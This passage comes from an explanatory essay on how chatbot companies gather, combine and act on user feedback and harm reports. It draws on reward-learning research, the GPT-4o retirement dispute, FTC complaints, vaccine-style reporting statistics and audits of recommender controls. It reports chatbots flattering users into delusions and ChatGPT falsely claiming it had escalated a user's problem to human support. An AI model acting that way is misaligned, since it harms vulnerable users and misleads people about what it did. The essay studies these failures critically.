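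However, the feedback came from the model that had planted the error, so it drew on exact information about the error that most users don't have. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues found that people often fall back on instructions like "Improve the flow", and one participant said they sometimes knew what they meant but couldn't find words that the model would follow. Such feedback belongs nearer the top of the table.

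The team also used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The large model addressed the user's point 70 per cent of the time without seeing the feedback and 89 per cent of the time with it, while the small model went from 26 to 53 per cent. This result is much less secure, because a judge model decided whether each new answer had addressed the feedback, and a model that has seen the feedback has an obvious advantage on that measure. When humans checked the judge's verdicts, agreement (kappa) was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations.

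Gemini 3.1 Pro, a strong model, compared the large model's revisions of the damaged answers side by side. It chose the version written without feedback 37.8 per cent of the time and the version written with feedback 27.2 per cent, and the rest were ties. Some of those choices were reasonable because both versions had often fixed the error, so the researchers then looked at the cases in which only the version with feedback had fixed it. Gemini chose the correct answer in 54.6 per cent of them. In the real conversations the figure was 34 per cent, though a tie counted as a mistake.

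Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more and substance less, and that the judge favoured style. They also found that models were worse at judging answers to requests where they couldn't correct the error unaided. A model that fails to detect a missing condition when revising a command will probably also fail to detect it when grading one.

Both studies find that automatic judges often prefer answers written without the feedback. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the feedback is noisy, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues as a sign that the judges fail to detect what the feedback adds. The second explanation is convincing for planted errors, because these have a right answer and the judge often misses it.

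The judge not seeing the feedback doesn't fully explain Liu's results. Gemini saw only the original request and the two revisions, which matches the column in Liu's table where the judge did not see the feedback. In that column, the answers using feedback won only 19 and 9 per cent of the time, and the missing feedback may well be the reason. But when Liu's judge could read the feedback, those answers still won slightly less than half the time.

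Differences in design could explain some of this. In Liu's experiment, the model that used the feedback was also given the old answer and may have stayed too close to it, while the model it was compared with started from scratch. In the later experiment, both versions were revisions of the same flawed answer. The later study also removed feedback that seemed to reflect one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, and kept only the 47.9 per cent that a model classified as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Liu's training data included both kinds, and a model that learns from one user's request for a vegan recipe may give the next user a worse answer.

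Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. They expect their findings to hold for training too, but a correct revision of one answer doesn't guarantee that a model trained on thousands of revisions will improve. Kleine Buening and colleagues did train on real follow-up messages, taken from WildChat, and mostly saw gains, which is encouraging. But their main experiments don't compare this with training only on whether the same messages were positive or negative, so they can't show how much of the gain came from what the messages said.

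What users write seems to contain information that models lack, and a company that records only whether the feedback was positive or negative loses much of it. It is still uncertain whether current training methods can make good use of that information across a wide range of requests.

### What the experiments leave out

These experiments mostly concern people who wanted a better answer to a question. They test mathematics, code, knowledge, writing and following instructions. None measured whether training on someone's account of distress, dependence or a damaged relationship made a chatbot less likely to cause the same harm again.

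The filter for personal taste shows why the results may not carry over. A model could reasonably judge that "I needed someone to stop me" should not apply to everyone who wants help with a resignation email, and the complaint would then be removed from the data. Yet the chatbot encouraged a decision someone was making late at night and in anger, which may be a fault that affects many people. To keep such complaints, the filter would have to test them against users in a similar state rather than users with the same request.

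The automatic judges are a bigger worry, because if they overlook a missing condition in a database command, they may also overlook the difference between a reply that slows someone down and one that politely congratulates them. Using human judges instead would help less than expected, because people rate agreeable answers highly when they read them, before they know the outcome. Liang and colleagues' experiment with shoppers suggests asking for ratings after the outcome is known, but nobody can show a participant how a resignation would have turned out.

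A direct test could start with accounts like those the Human Line collects, if the people who wrote them agreed. Researchers would link each account to the whole conversation instead of the last reply. They would train one version of a model on whether each account is positive or negative and another on what the account says, then run long conversations in which a simulated user slowly talks themselves into a bad decision. They could measure how early each version objects and whether it maintains the objection when the user pushes back. People who had been through something similar could read the transcripts and say whether they would have listened to the objection.

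The test would also need simulated users who have spent a year thinking about resigning, have another job lined up and only want a well-written email. A version that also tried to stop them would have learned to disagree, which the woman didn't ask for.

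## How the accounts of many users are combined

A chatbot that learns to slow down a woman about to resign in anger may also slow down people who have planned their resignation for a year. If a company serves the same model to everyone, any change made for one person affects all the others, so the company has to decide whose accounts count for more. Often no one decides this deliberately, and the weighting is a by-product of the training procedure.

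### When most people gain and a few lose a lot

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot and the company is considering a warmer style. Ninety of them would each gain 1 unit because their conversations would be a little more pleasant. The other ten would each lose 20 because the warmth would keep them up at night or feed a delusion. (These numbers are invented.) If everyone picks the style that is better for them, the warmer style wins 90 per cent of the comparisons, even though its total effect is 90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110.

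A reward model trained on these comparisons would still give warmth a higher reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2. The difference would be the same if the ten lost only 2 units each, for a total effect of +70, because a comparison records which style someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what reward learning computes when users' choices depend on things missing from the reward model's input, such as who the user is, their mood and the standard they are applying. They call these things "hidden context". They prove that, with enough comparisons, a standard reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random user prefers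 it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

With only two styles, the majority's favourite wins. The table adds a third style, which is warm in tone but willing to disagree.

| Style | Effect on each of the 90 | Effect on each of the 10 | Total effect | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present style | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Warmer | +1 | −20 | −110 | 0.90 |
| Warm but willing to disagree | +0.8 | +1 | +82 | 0.55 |

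The third style is better for everyone than the current one, and it has the best total. But the warmer style beats it because ninety people like the warmer style very slightly more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The omission saves most students a moment's reading, but it means a few never learn how they could afford college.

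The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Reward learning does rank answers correctly if the differences between people follow the same pattern for every answer, but a harm that falls heavily on a few people breaks that condition. The researchers also point out that giving more weight to people who feel strongly could hand control to whoever has the most extreme preferences. It would also encourage people to exaggerate. Under Borda count, too, voters can sometimes do better by misreporting what they want.

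Their partial remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide where people's judgements conflict. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no label showing which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A version of the new model that ranked answers by the low end of their range did so 13.4 per cent of the time, and was almost as good at recognising helpful answers.

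In the example of the 100 users, this method could show that people disagree about the warmer style, but not that the ten lose 20 units each rather than 2, because the comparisons don't contain that information. To learn that, someone would have to read what the ten wrote or ask them.

The example is also too optimistic in assuming that the ten users know the warmer style is bad for them. Many users enjoy conversations that may harm them. If these ten do too, the warmer response will win every comparison, and the total effect will still be −110.

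### The dispute over GPT-4o

OpenAI faced a conflict of this kind over GPT-4o, the model that had flattered Allan Brooks. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o came back for paying subscribers, some of whom had grown attached to its people-pleasing style.

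On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model after "a subset of Plus and Pro users", its paying customers, told it that they wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

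Many of the remaining users were not satisfied. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice users would get. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people were trying to recreate the model for themselves.

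OpenAI therefore heard from Brooks and others that GPT-4o had harmed them, and from other users that losing it would. Some of the second group may have been distressed only because they depended on the model, but a dependent person can still be hurt by a sudden loss, and OpenAI is partly responsible for that dependence. Their distress does not show that OpenAI should have kept the model, but it is a stronger argument for withdrawing it more slowly, with more than 15 days' notice and some help for people who found it hard.

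The 0.1 per cent figure is a poor measure of how much was at stake. If it covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it includes people on the free version, who may not have been able to choose GPT-4o. It also counts people without measuring what they stood to lose. OpenAI estimates that an even smaller share of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and nobody would accept that as a reason to ignore them. A company can reasonably decide that an old model costs too much to maintain for so few people, but that decision doesn't show how much those people lost.

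The August protest was unusually successful feedback. The protesters got what they asked for and could check by opening the menu of models. They had advantages over someone like Brooks because they were paying customers who all wanted the same thing, and OpenAI could do it in a day. A person harmed by GPT-4o might have stopped paying, and would be asking for a change in behaviour that nobody yet knew how to specify. OpenAI cited low usage and better successors as its reasons for the retirement and didn't mention users who said the model had harmed them, so an outsider can't tell whether their accounts influenced the decision.

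Even the users whose successful feedback shaped GPT-5.1 had that model in ChatGPT only briefly. OpenAI removed it on March 11, less than four weeks after it removed GPT-4o, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### Who complains and who stays silent

Counting complaints gives the wrong priorities even if everyone who complains is right. Suppose a chatbot's needless refusals annoy 200,000 users, and one in a hundred of them complains. The chatbot also draws another 100 users into delusions, and one in ten of them complains. The company receives 2,000 complaints about refusals and ten about delusions. The delusions look like a problem 200 times smaller, even though the people who had them were ten times as likely to complain.

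If a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and a delusion does 5,000, the 100 people with delusions suffer 500,000 units of harm in total, compared with 200,000 for everyone who was needlessly refused. These figures are invented, and any real ones would be open to dispute. But ranking problems by the number of complaints also involves a judgment about harm, because it treats every complaint as equally serious.

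People with delusions may well be less likely to complain, because many still believe what the chatbot told them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite research on existing reporting systems showing that different groups report different problems at different rates. They also warn of the opposite distortion, in which a crowd floods a system with complaints to get its way, as in organised campaigns of bad product reviews.

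When users complain in public, problems that make good posts get more attention. Dai, Raji and colleagues compare two problems that users raised in the spring of 2025. The flattery after the April update affected nearly everyone and was easy to mock. Likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough tally of complaints, which the researchers think is one reason OpenAI acted so decisively. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of using ChatGPT. Those stories reached national magazines, but OpenAI had published no comparable response when the researchers wrote in June. They admit a simpler explanation, that a company can undo an update much more easily than it can fix a problem with several causes.

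### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Some accounts of harm have gone to the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). For Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, reporters requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT and received 93. Some were about subscriptions that people couldn't cancel or scam sites posing as ChatGPT. One person said their dog fell ill after they followed ChatGPT's advice on feeding a puppy, and another said they burned their skin cleaning a washing machine. Several described delusions or severe distress. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify any of the complaints.

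In one complaint to the FTC, a mother in Utah said that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number for the company.

Another account came from a user in Pennsylvania with dangerously high blood pressure, who had spent three days in April 2025 writing about past trauma with ChatGPT's help. When the user asked ChatGPT to compile and save the work, it replied that it had escalated the problem to human support, that it was contacting support every hour and that the user could rest. The user reported that none of this was true, and that when later asked for the work back, ChatGPT returned mostly blank documents, fragments and rewritten passages.

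ChatGPT gave Brooks much the same false assurance a month later. Either account alone could describe an isolated failure, but together they suggest a fault that OpenAI could have tested for in an afternoon. One account was in an FTC database and the other in OpenAI's support inbox, so nobody was likely to compare them.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports about 200 complaints about major AI companies in an FTC database for law enforcement. They include quite different disputes, such as one in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), in which a customer who had accidentally deleted their account says that OpenAI refused to restore it.

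These complaints are valuable because people wrote them freely and sent them to someone other than the company. They are much less useful for measurement. Ninety-three complaints is a tiny number for a product with 700 million weekly users, even if most of those users live outside the United States. The complaints also don't follow a common format, so one gives the exact number of messages exchanged while another omits the writer's age.

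### How medicine learns from reports

Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A trial with a few thousand volunteers can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug is on sale. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for such reports in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

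The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) works on the same principle. Patients can report anything that happened to them after a vaccination, and manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. Each report identifies the vaccine and its batch, and describes the event and the patient. A single report proves little, because some people fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence. Staff therefore look for events reported more often than expected, then investigate whether the vaccine caused them.

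Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned and requires the bank to respond, which helps the person who complained. Academics have found worrying patterns across the complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no new law or enforcement action that came from looking at them as a whole. An AI company could likewise answer every user without noticing that hundreds had described the same problem.

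Chatbots are harder to monitor than vaccines in some ways. A chatbot behaves differently in each conversation and may change from one month to the next, whereas every dose in a vaccine batch is meant to be the same. Complaints such as "it kept agreeing with me" also lack an accepted medical definition like that of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A reporting system for chatbots could still require professionals to report harms, as vaccine systems do. A psychiatrist who admits a patient after weeks of late-night conversations with a chatbot can recognise a harm that the patient may deny, and report it even if the patient never does.

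### Collecting reports about AI systems

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting. People report their experiences with one AI system, an organisation combines the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action. Existing AI incident databases don't fit this definition, because they mostly collect news stories about many systems. The researchers know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

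Reports could come from anyone the system affects, including friends and relatives. They could describe one bad answer or several weeks in which a chatbot told someone's partner that they were a "chosen one". A report could also include the transcript, the date, how serious the person thinks the harm was and what should have happened instead.

The organisation could then group the reports by sender or by wording, using a language model or older text-analysis software for the wording. It should decide beforehand what it is looking for and what it will do if it finds it. In the researchers' sketch for ChatGPT, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments. If they reveal widespread dangerous behaviour, OpenAI returns to the previous model and investigates why its own tests missed the problem. It could also write to the people who reported the behaviour to tell them what had changed.

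It matters a lot who runs the system. OpenAI could check reports against its own records and fix the model, but it could also ignore them or keep the findings to itself. An outside body has less information and can't change the model, though it can go to the press or to court. Mozilla acted as an outside body when it ran RegretsReporter, a browser extension that people used to report YouTube recommendations they regretted. It found that people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed anything in response to the findings. Fairfare, which collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, has influenced legislation. But outside projects often run out of money, and UberCheats, a similar browser extension, no longer exists.

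Some faults are worth investigating after a single report. For example, one credible report that ChatGPT had claimed to contact human support would have been enough to justify a test. A company that waits for reports to accumulate before reading any of them will be slow to find the harms that a single person can describe well.

### Testing for a pattern

Statistics are needed when each report could be a coincidence, or when a harm falls mainly on one group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a test for the second case in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*.

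Suppose people who mostly use a chatbot after midnight make up 5 per cent of its users but send 30 per cent of the reports of harm. (The numbers are again invented.) Call the group's share of users μ⁰ and its share of reports μ. An analyst tests whether

μ > βμ⁰

where β is the degree of overrepresentation that would cause concern. If β is 2, the group has to send more than 10 per cent of reports.

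The group might send more reports because it suffers more harm, or because its members are readier to report. Let b be the largest factor by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harm could exceed the average. If the test succeeds, the group's rate of harm is at least β / b times the average. With β at 2 and b at 1.25, night users suffer harm at least 1.6 times as often as the average user. But if they might be twice as ready to report, β / b is 1, and the result doesn't show that they suffer more harm than average. The analyst can't determine b from reports alone, so has to assume a value or find other evidence.

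The analyst also can't just watch the figures until the group's share looks high. Someone who checks after every report has many chances to be misled by a run of bad luck. One version of the test avoids this by treating the reports as a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each report by

1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. With βμ⁰ at 0.1 and λ at 1, a report from a night user multiplies the stake by 1.9, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If night users sent 10 per cent of reports, the bets would break even on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. If they send 30 per cent, the stake typically grows by about 13 per cent with each report.

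The analyst flags a group when its stake reaches the number of groups tested divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For 20 groups and a 10 per cent chance, the threshold is 20 / 0.1 = 200, which the stake for night users would reach after about 50 reports. However long the analyst continues, the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group stays at or below 10 per cent.

The researchers ran their test on real VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, just before regulators authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds. A quicker version, whose protection against false alarms is only approximate, flagged the young men on February 22,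 after 34 reports. Doctors later confirmed that young men were most at risk. The researchers think the test might have found this with less data than the original studies used. But someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, and that suspicion came from doctors describing individual patients.

A second experiment used 2019 data on mortgage applicants whom three large US lenders had rejected. The researchers simulated the applicants' reports because nobody had collected real ones. They wanted to find groups in which lenders rejected unusually many people with healthy finances, even though people with bad finances might complain too. With β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports if applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain, and after 403 if they were the least likely. Either way, the first group flagged had suffered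 such rejections about 1.7 times as often as average. The quicker version was less reliable. In one setting where applicants with bad finances complained most, the groups it flagged first had suffered such rejections on average only 5 per cent more often than everyone else.

When two groups are equally overrepresented, the test detects the larger one first, a weakness that matters for the ten people in the first example. Suppose another group makes up 0.5 per cent of users and sends 3 per cent of reports, making it overrepresented sixfold, like the night users. It would take about 500 reports for the stake to reach 200, ten times as many as for the night users. That is still far better than counting complaints, which might never reveal so small a group.

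The analyst also needs to know how many users belong to each group. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that at one large medical centre, 61 per cent of patients with "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. To tell whether people having a first episode are at greater risk, we would need to compare that figure with their share of all the centre's patients with psychosis. An AI company would have more trouble, because it doesn't know which users are becoming ill. If a harm affects everyone equally, as the flattery in April 2025 nearly did, no group is overrepresented. To detect such a harm, the company would have to compare reports over time, as VAERS staff compare them with an expected rate.

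### Letting each person choose

Personalisation seems to make this weighing unnecessary. If each of the 100 users could choose a style, the ninety could have the warmer one and the ten could keep the old one. The total effect would be +90 instead of −110, and neither group would have to outvote the other. It also accommodates people's good reasons for wanting different things from a chatbot. OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm let people who miss GPT-4o have some of what they liked about it without imposing it on others.

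This works only if the ten people at risk choose well. Each of them who picks the warmer style loses 20 units, so if five do, the total is 90 − 100 = −10. Much of what we know about sycophancy suggests that some would. A person with a delusion will probably prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and a menu of styles makes such a chatbot easy to find.

The danger is greater when the system adapts by itself. A person who sets the warmth to maximum has made a decision and can reverse it, but a model that learns from someone's reactions may become more agreeable without their noticing. Using simulated users, Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot can learn to treat its most vulnerable users worst. Personal settings also don't protect people other than the user, such as the wife of a man who is happy with a chatbot that always takes his side against her.

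A company could reduce these risks by limiting what users can adjust. The third style in the table was warm and still willing to disagree, and most of what people missed in GPT-4o may have been the warmth. Users could choose the tone, length and humour, but every version would have to correct dangerous beliefs and let people leave when they want to. Some users will resent being contradicted by a chatbot they have asked to be supportive, and sometimes the contradiction will be wrong. But restricting only a few kinds of behaviour is easier to defend than choosing a single personality for everyone.

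Settings can also protect people. The man who talks to his chatbot until three in the morning could tell it at lunchtime to stop asking questions once he has said goodnight. He would get what he wanted without making anyone else's chatbot colder.

Personalisation makes reports harder to combine, since two people who complain about ChatGPT may have been using it with very different settings. But the company knows how many people use each setting, so it can test for overrepresented groups. If people who choose the warmest setting send far more than their share of reports about lost sleep, the company has good reason to investigate. Lonely people may be more likely both to choose that setting and to lie awake, so the pattern alone wouldn't prove that the warmth was to blame. To test whether it was, the company could give a random half of new users a slightly less warm default and ask both halves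 a few months later how they were sleeping.

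## Giving feedback to a system one cannot inspect

Users in an experiment that compared a warmer chatbot with a cooler one wouldn't know which they had been given, what the company learned from their answers, or what it did next. People who press a feedback button or write a complaint are in much the same position, and this is the basis of an objection to asking them for feedback at all:

- Anyone who helps to train a system should know what their signal does to it.
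- Users can't find out whether anyone read their feedback, how the company used it or what it changed.
- Companies that ask for feedback therefore take people's work and data and give them no control in return.

Each of these claims is partly right.

### What pressing the button sends

According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" lets OpenAI train on users' conversations and is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users can turn it off, but if they then press thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around it.

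Google says its equivalent setting for Gemini, Keep activity, is also on by default for adults. The table compares the companies' terms for feedback in the second half of 2026. Google's terms come from its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and Anthropic's come from *How long do you store my data?*

| Chatbot | What the company may use when someone gives feedback | How long it keeps this |
|---|---|---|
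| ChatGPT | The entire conversation | Not stated on its help pages about training |
| Gemini, with Keep activity off | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Up to three years |
| Claude | The entire conversation | Five years |

The companies have good reason to want the context, because nobody could judge the complaint of the man who can't stop talking to his chatbot without seeing the question that kept him up. But someone who has opted out of training because they talk to ChatGPT about their marriage has to choose between keeping that conversation private and reporting that it hurt them. A feedback button could instead let users choose whether to send one reply or the whole conversation, and whether the company may train on what it receives or only read it.

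Users can stop future use of their chats more easily than they can undo past use. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after someone opts out. Anthropic also excludes earlier chats from future training, but they stay in models it has already trained. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. OpenAI may also train on customer support conversations if the training setting is on.

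Like Anthropic, Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Either company could still tell people what became of their complaints by giving each report a random number that only the sender knows, and posting the outcome under that number.

### The contractors who read conversations

Some users' conversations reach human readers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read what people type to ChatGPT. The contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. They sometimes see whole conversations, but they don't see usernames. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Someone who works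 with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users knew about the human review.

Other outlets have reported more details from the investigation. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports that reviewers summarise the user's goal and then score several possible replies from one to seven. They also see a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about the user. In some of the conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, one reviewer said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The news site The Insider adds that Anthropic reviews chats this way only if users have turned on a setting that allows it.

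The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop talking as if it were a person. Many people whom GPT-4o harmed would have asked for these changes. So companies do sometimes act on the problems users describe, though the documents don't show that users' complaints prompted this work.

However, scoring replies is a different job from handling complaints. Suppose a reviewer gets the conversation of the woman who resigned by email. A polite draft will score well if the reviewer writes that she wanted a resignation letter, but badly if the reviewer writes that she was angry and about to do something she couldn't undo. Whether the score reflects her complaint depends on a summary she will never see or have a chance to correct.

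International Business Times reports that OpenAI didn't directly answer when 404 Media asked whether it had explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts. OpenAI later pointed to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Google's notice is clearer and warns people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. But people who report harm often have little to enter except such information. These warnings are also easy to miss or ignore. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that people gave Meta's chatbots private details, including their real names, which the contractors could read.

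OpenAI could publish its reviewers' guidelines without exposing anyone's chats. People who had complained about flattery could then see, without waiting for a leak, that the company was at least trying to reduce it.

### Testing the buttons from outside

Researchers have tested what feedback changes without access to the system's workings, though they did it on video sites. In *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested whether YouTube's controls stopped it recommending videos that people didn't want. 22,722 volunteers took part through Mozilla's RegretsReporter browser extension.

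The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension used that group's assigned YouTube control in the background, except in the comparison group, where it sent YouTube nothing. Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was similar to a rejected video.

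| What the extension pressed | Bad recommendations | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The last column comes from Mozilla and shows how far each rate fell below the control group's 39 per cent. The rates come from Tubefilter (2022), which describes them as percentages of participants, although Mozilla's chart is based on pairs of videos. The assistants assessed pairs that Mozilla classed as high-risk, so the 39 per cent is not the share of all YouTube recommendations that were unwanted.

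One volunteer rejected a video called "A Grandma Ate Cookie Dough For Lunch Every Week" by removing it from their history. A week later, YouTube recommended one about a student who ate 108 gummy antacids, and similar videos kept appearing for months. The controls did have some effect, but many volunteers, who had no control group to compare themselves with, believed they did nothing.

A later audit found a much larger effect. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created simulated users who each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. On average, pressing "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No method significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside the video being watched.

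Mozilla's figure for the same button was 11 per cent. The simulated users did nothing but press it repeatedly about a single topic, while Mozilla's volunteers pressed it when they chose to and may have kept watching similar videos. The teams also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos resembling a rejected one, and Liu and colleagues measured how much of the homepage a topic took up. Both results could be right if the button works for people who persist but does little for people who use it occasionally. Of the 300 American adults in Liu's survey, 44 per cent didn't know about the button.

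Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a similar audit of TikTok. They copied one account's viewing history to several others, so that the accounts started out the same, and then made each behave differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 per cent for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75 per cent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for an account that had never shown an interest. The button worked very well, but TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press on the video.

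The researchers then had some accounts start watching the topic again. In accounts that had only skipped the videos, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. It returned less often in accounts that had used "Not Interested". TikTok could reasonably say that someone who watches cooking videos again has changed their mind. But a person trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment, and the algorithm may not distinguish the two cases. The same problem arises when the man tells his chatbot that he should sleep and then answers its next question.

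Chatbots are harder to audit in this way. On YouTube or TikTok, a click affects one person's recommendations, so researchers can compare people who clicked with people who didn't. A new version of ChatGPT goes to users whether or not they complained about the old one, so there is no comparison group. Outsiders can show that a new model flatters people less than its predecessor, but not that complaints were the reason. To establish that, OpenAI would have to train a second version without the complaints, which would be expensive.

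Kaplan's method should still work for a chatbot that adapts to each person. Researchers could create identical accounts, object to flattery from only one of them, and see whether the chatbot treated that account differently in later conversations. A person who only wants to know whether the harmful behaviour has stopped doesn't need proof of the cause. A public set of test conversations based on users' reports of harm, which anyone could run on each new model, would help a lot.

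### Seeing the system's reasons

People give better feedback when they can see what the system is doing with it. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*. They built a program that sorted messages into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. Some participants could see which words had influenced each decision and how much, and could add words, remove them or change their importance. The others had a version without explanations, which they could correct only by moving messages to the right folder.

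The sorting method, naive Bayes, multiplies together the evidence from each word. Suppose "Toronto" appears four times as often in hockey messages as in baseball ones. Each time the word occurs in a message, it multiplies the odds that the message is about hockey by 4. Someone who can see this factor, and knows that Toronto also has a baseball team, can reduce it to 1 in a single step, while someone who can't see it may have to move dozens of baseball messages before the program stops mistaking them for hockey messages.

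Participants who were given the explanations scored 52 per cent higher on understanding how the program worked, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This supports the idea that people should know what their feedback does, because otherwise they waste effort and the system learns the wrong thing.

But the program could show its reasons because it had a short list of words with a weight for each. A large language model has billions of weights, and no single one stands for flattery the way one number stood for "Toronto". The chatbot could describe its reasons in words, but the description might be false, as was what ChatGPT told Allan Brooks about its internal reports. A false explanation would be worse than none, because people would base their corrections on it.

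A company could show people the consequences of their feedback instead of giving them reasons. Before using the woman's complaint, it could show her how a model trained on similar complaints answers her original request, and how it answers someone who has planned their resignation for a year. She wouldn't learn anything about the weights, but she could tell whether the company had understood her.

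### Whether a witness needs to understand the machine

People don't need to understand a system before they give feedback on it. Patients, for example, can responsibly report side effects without knowing how a drug works. A woman who gets a rash after taking a new pill can describe the rash without knowing any chemistry. If patients had to understand the chemistry first, regulators would receive very few reports.

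The patient reports what happened, though, and an investigator decides what her report means. If the drug turns out to be dangerous, the regulator can withdraw it or order a warning. She can reasonably rely on the investigator to do the inspecting for her because the regulator has a legal duty to look, publishes its decisions and has to defend them to courts and legislators.

An investigator could do the same for chatbot users, but would need to see the complaints a company receives and test its models, including unreleased versions. They would also need the power to demand changes and a duty to publish what they found. The contractors in Project Lily have some of this access, since they read conversations, but nothing suggests that they have the power or the duty. Safety staff inside the company have more access, but their employer decides what they may publish. No one currently fills this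 role for most people who report harm from a chatbot.

The comparison also shows that the objection is strongest when feedback changes the product automatically. If a patient's report did that to the formula of a pill, we would want her to know a lot more before she sent it. A thumbs up that is used as a training reward works rather like that. When ChatGPT users gave good ratings to flattering answers, some of them may have helped to train a model that flattered people who had delusions. They weren't to blame, because they had no way of knowing. OpenAI was responsible, since it chose to train the model on their ratings.

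People don't need to understand a system to describe what it did to them, provided that someone accountable reads the description and decides what to do. When their feedback changes the model without anyone making that decision, the company should at least tell them so before they submit it.

### Unpaid work

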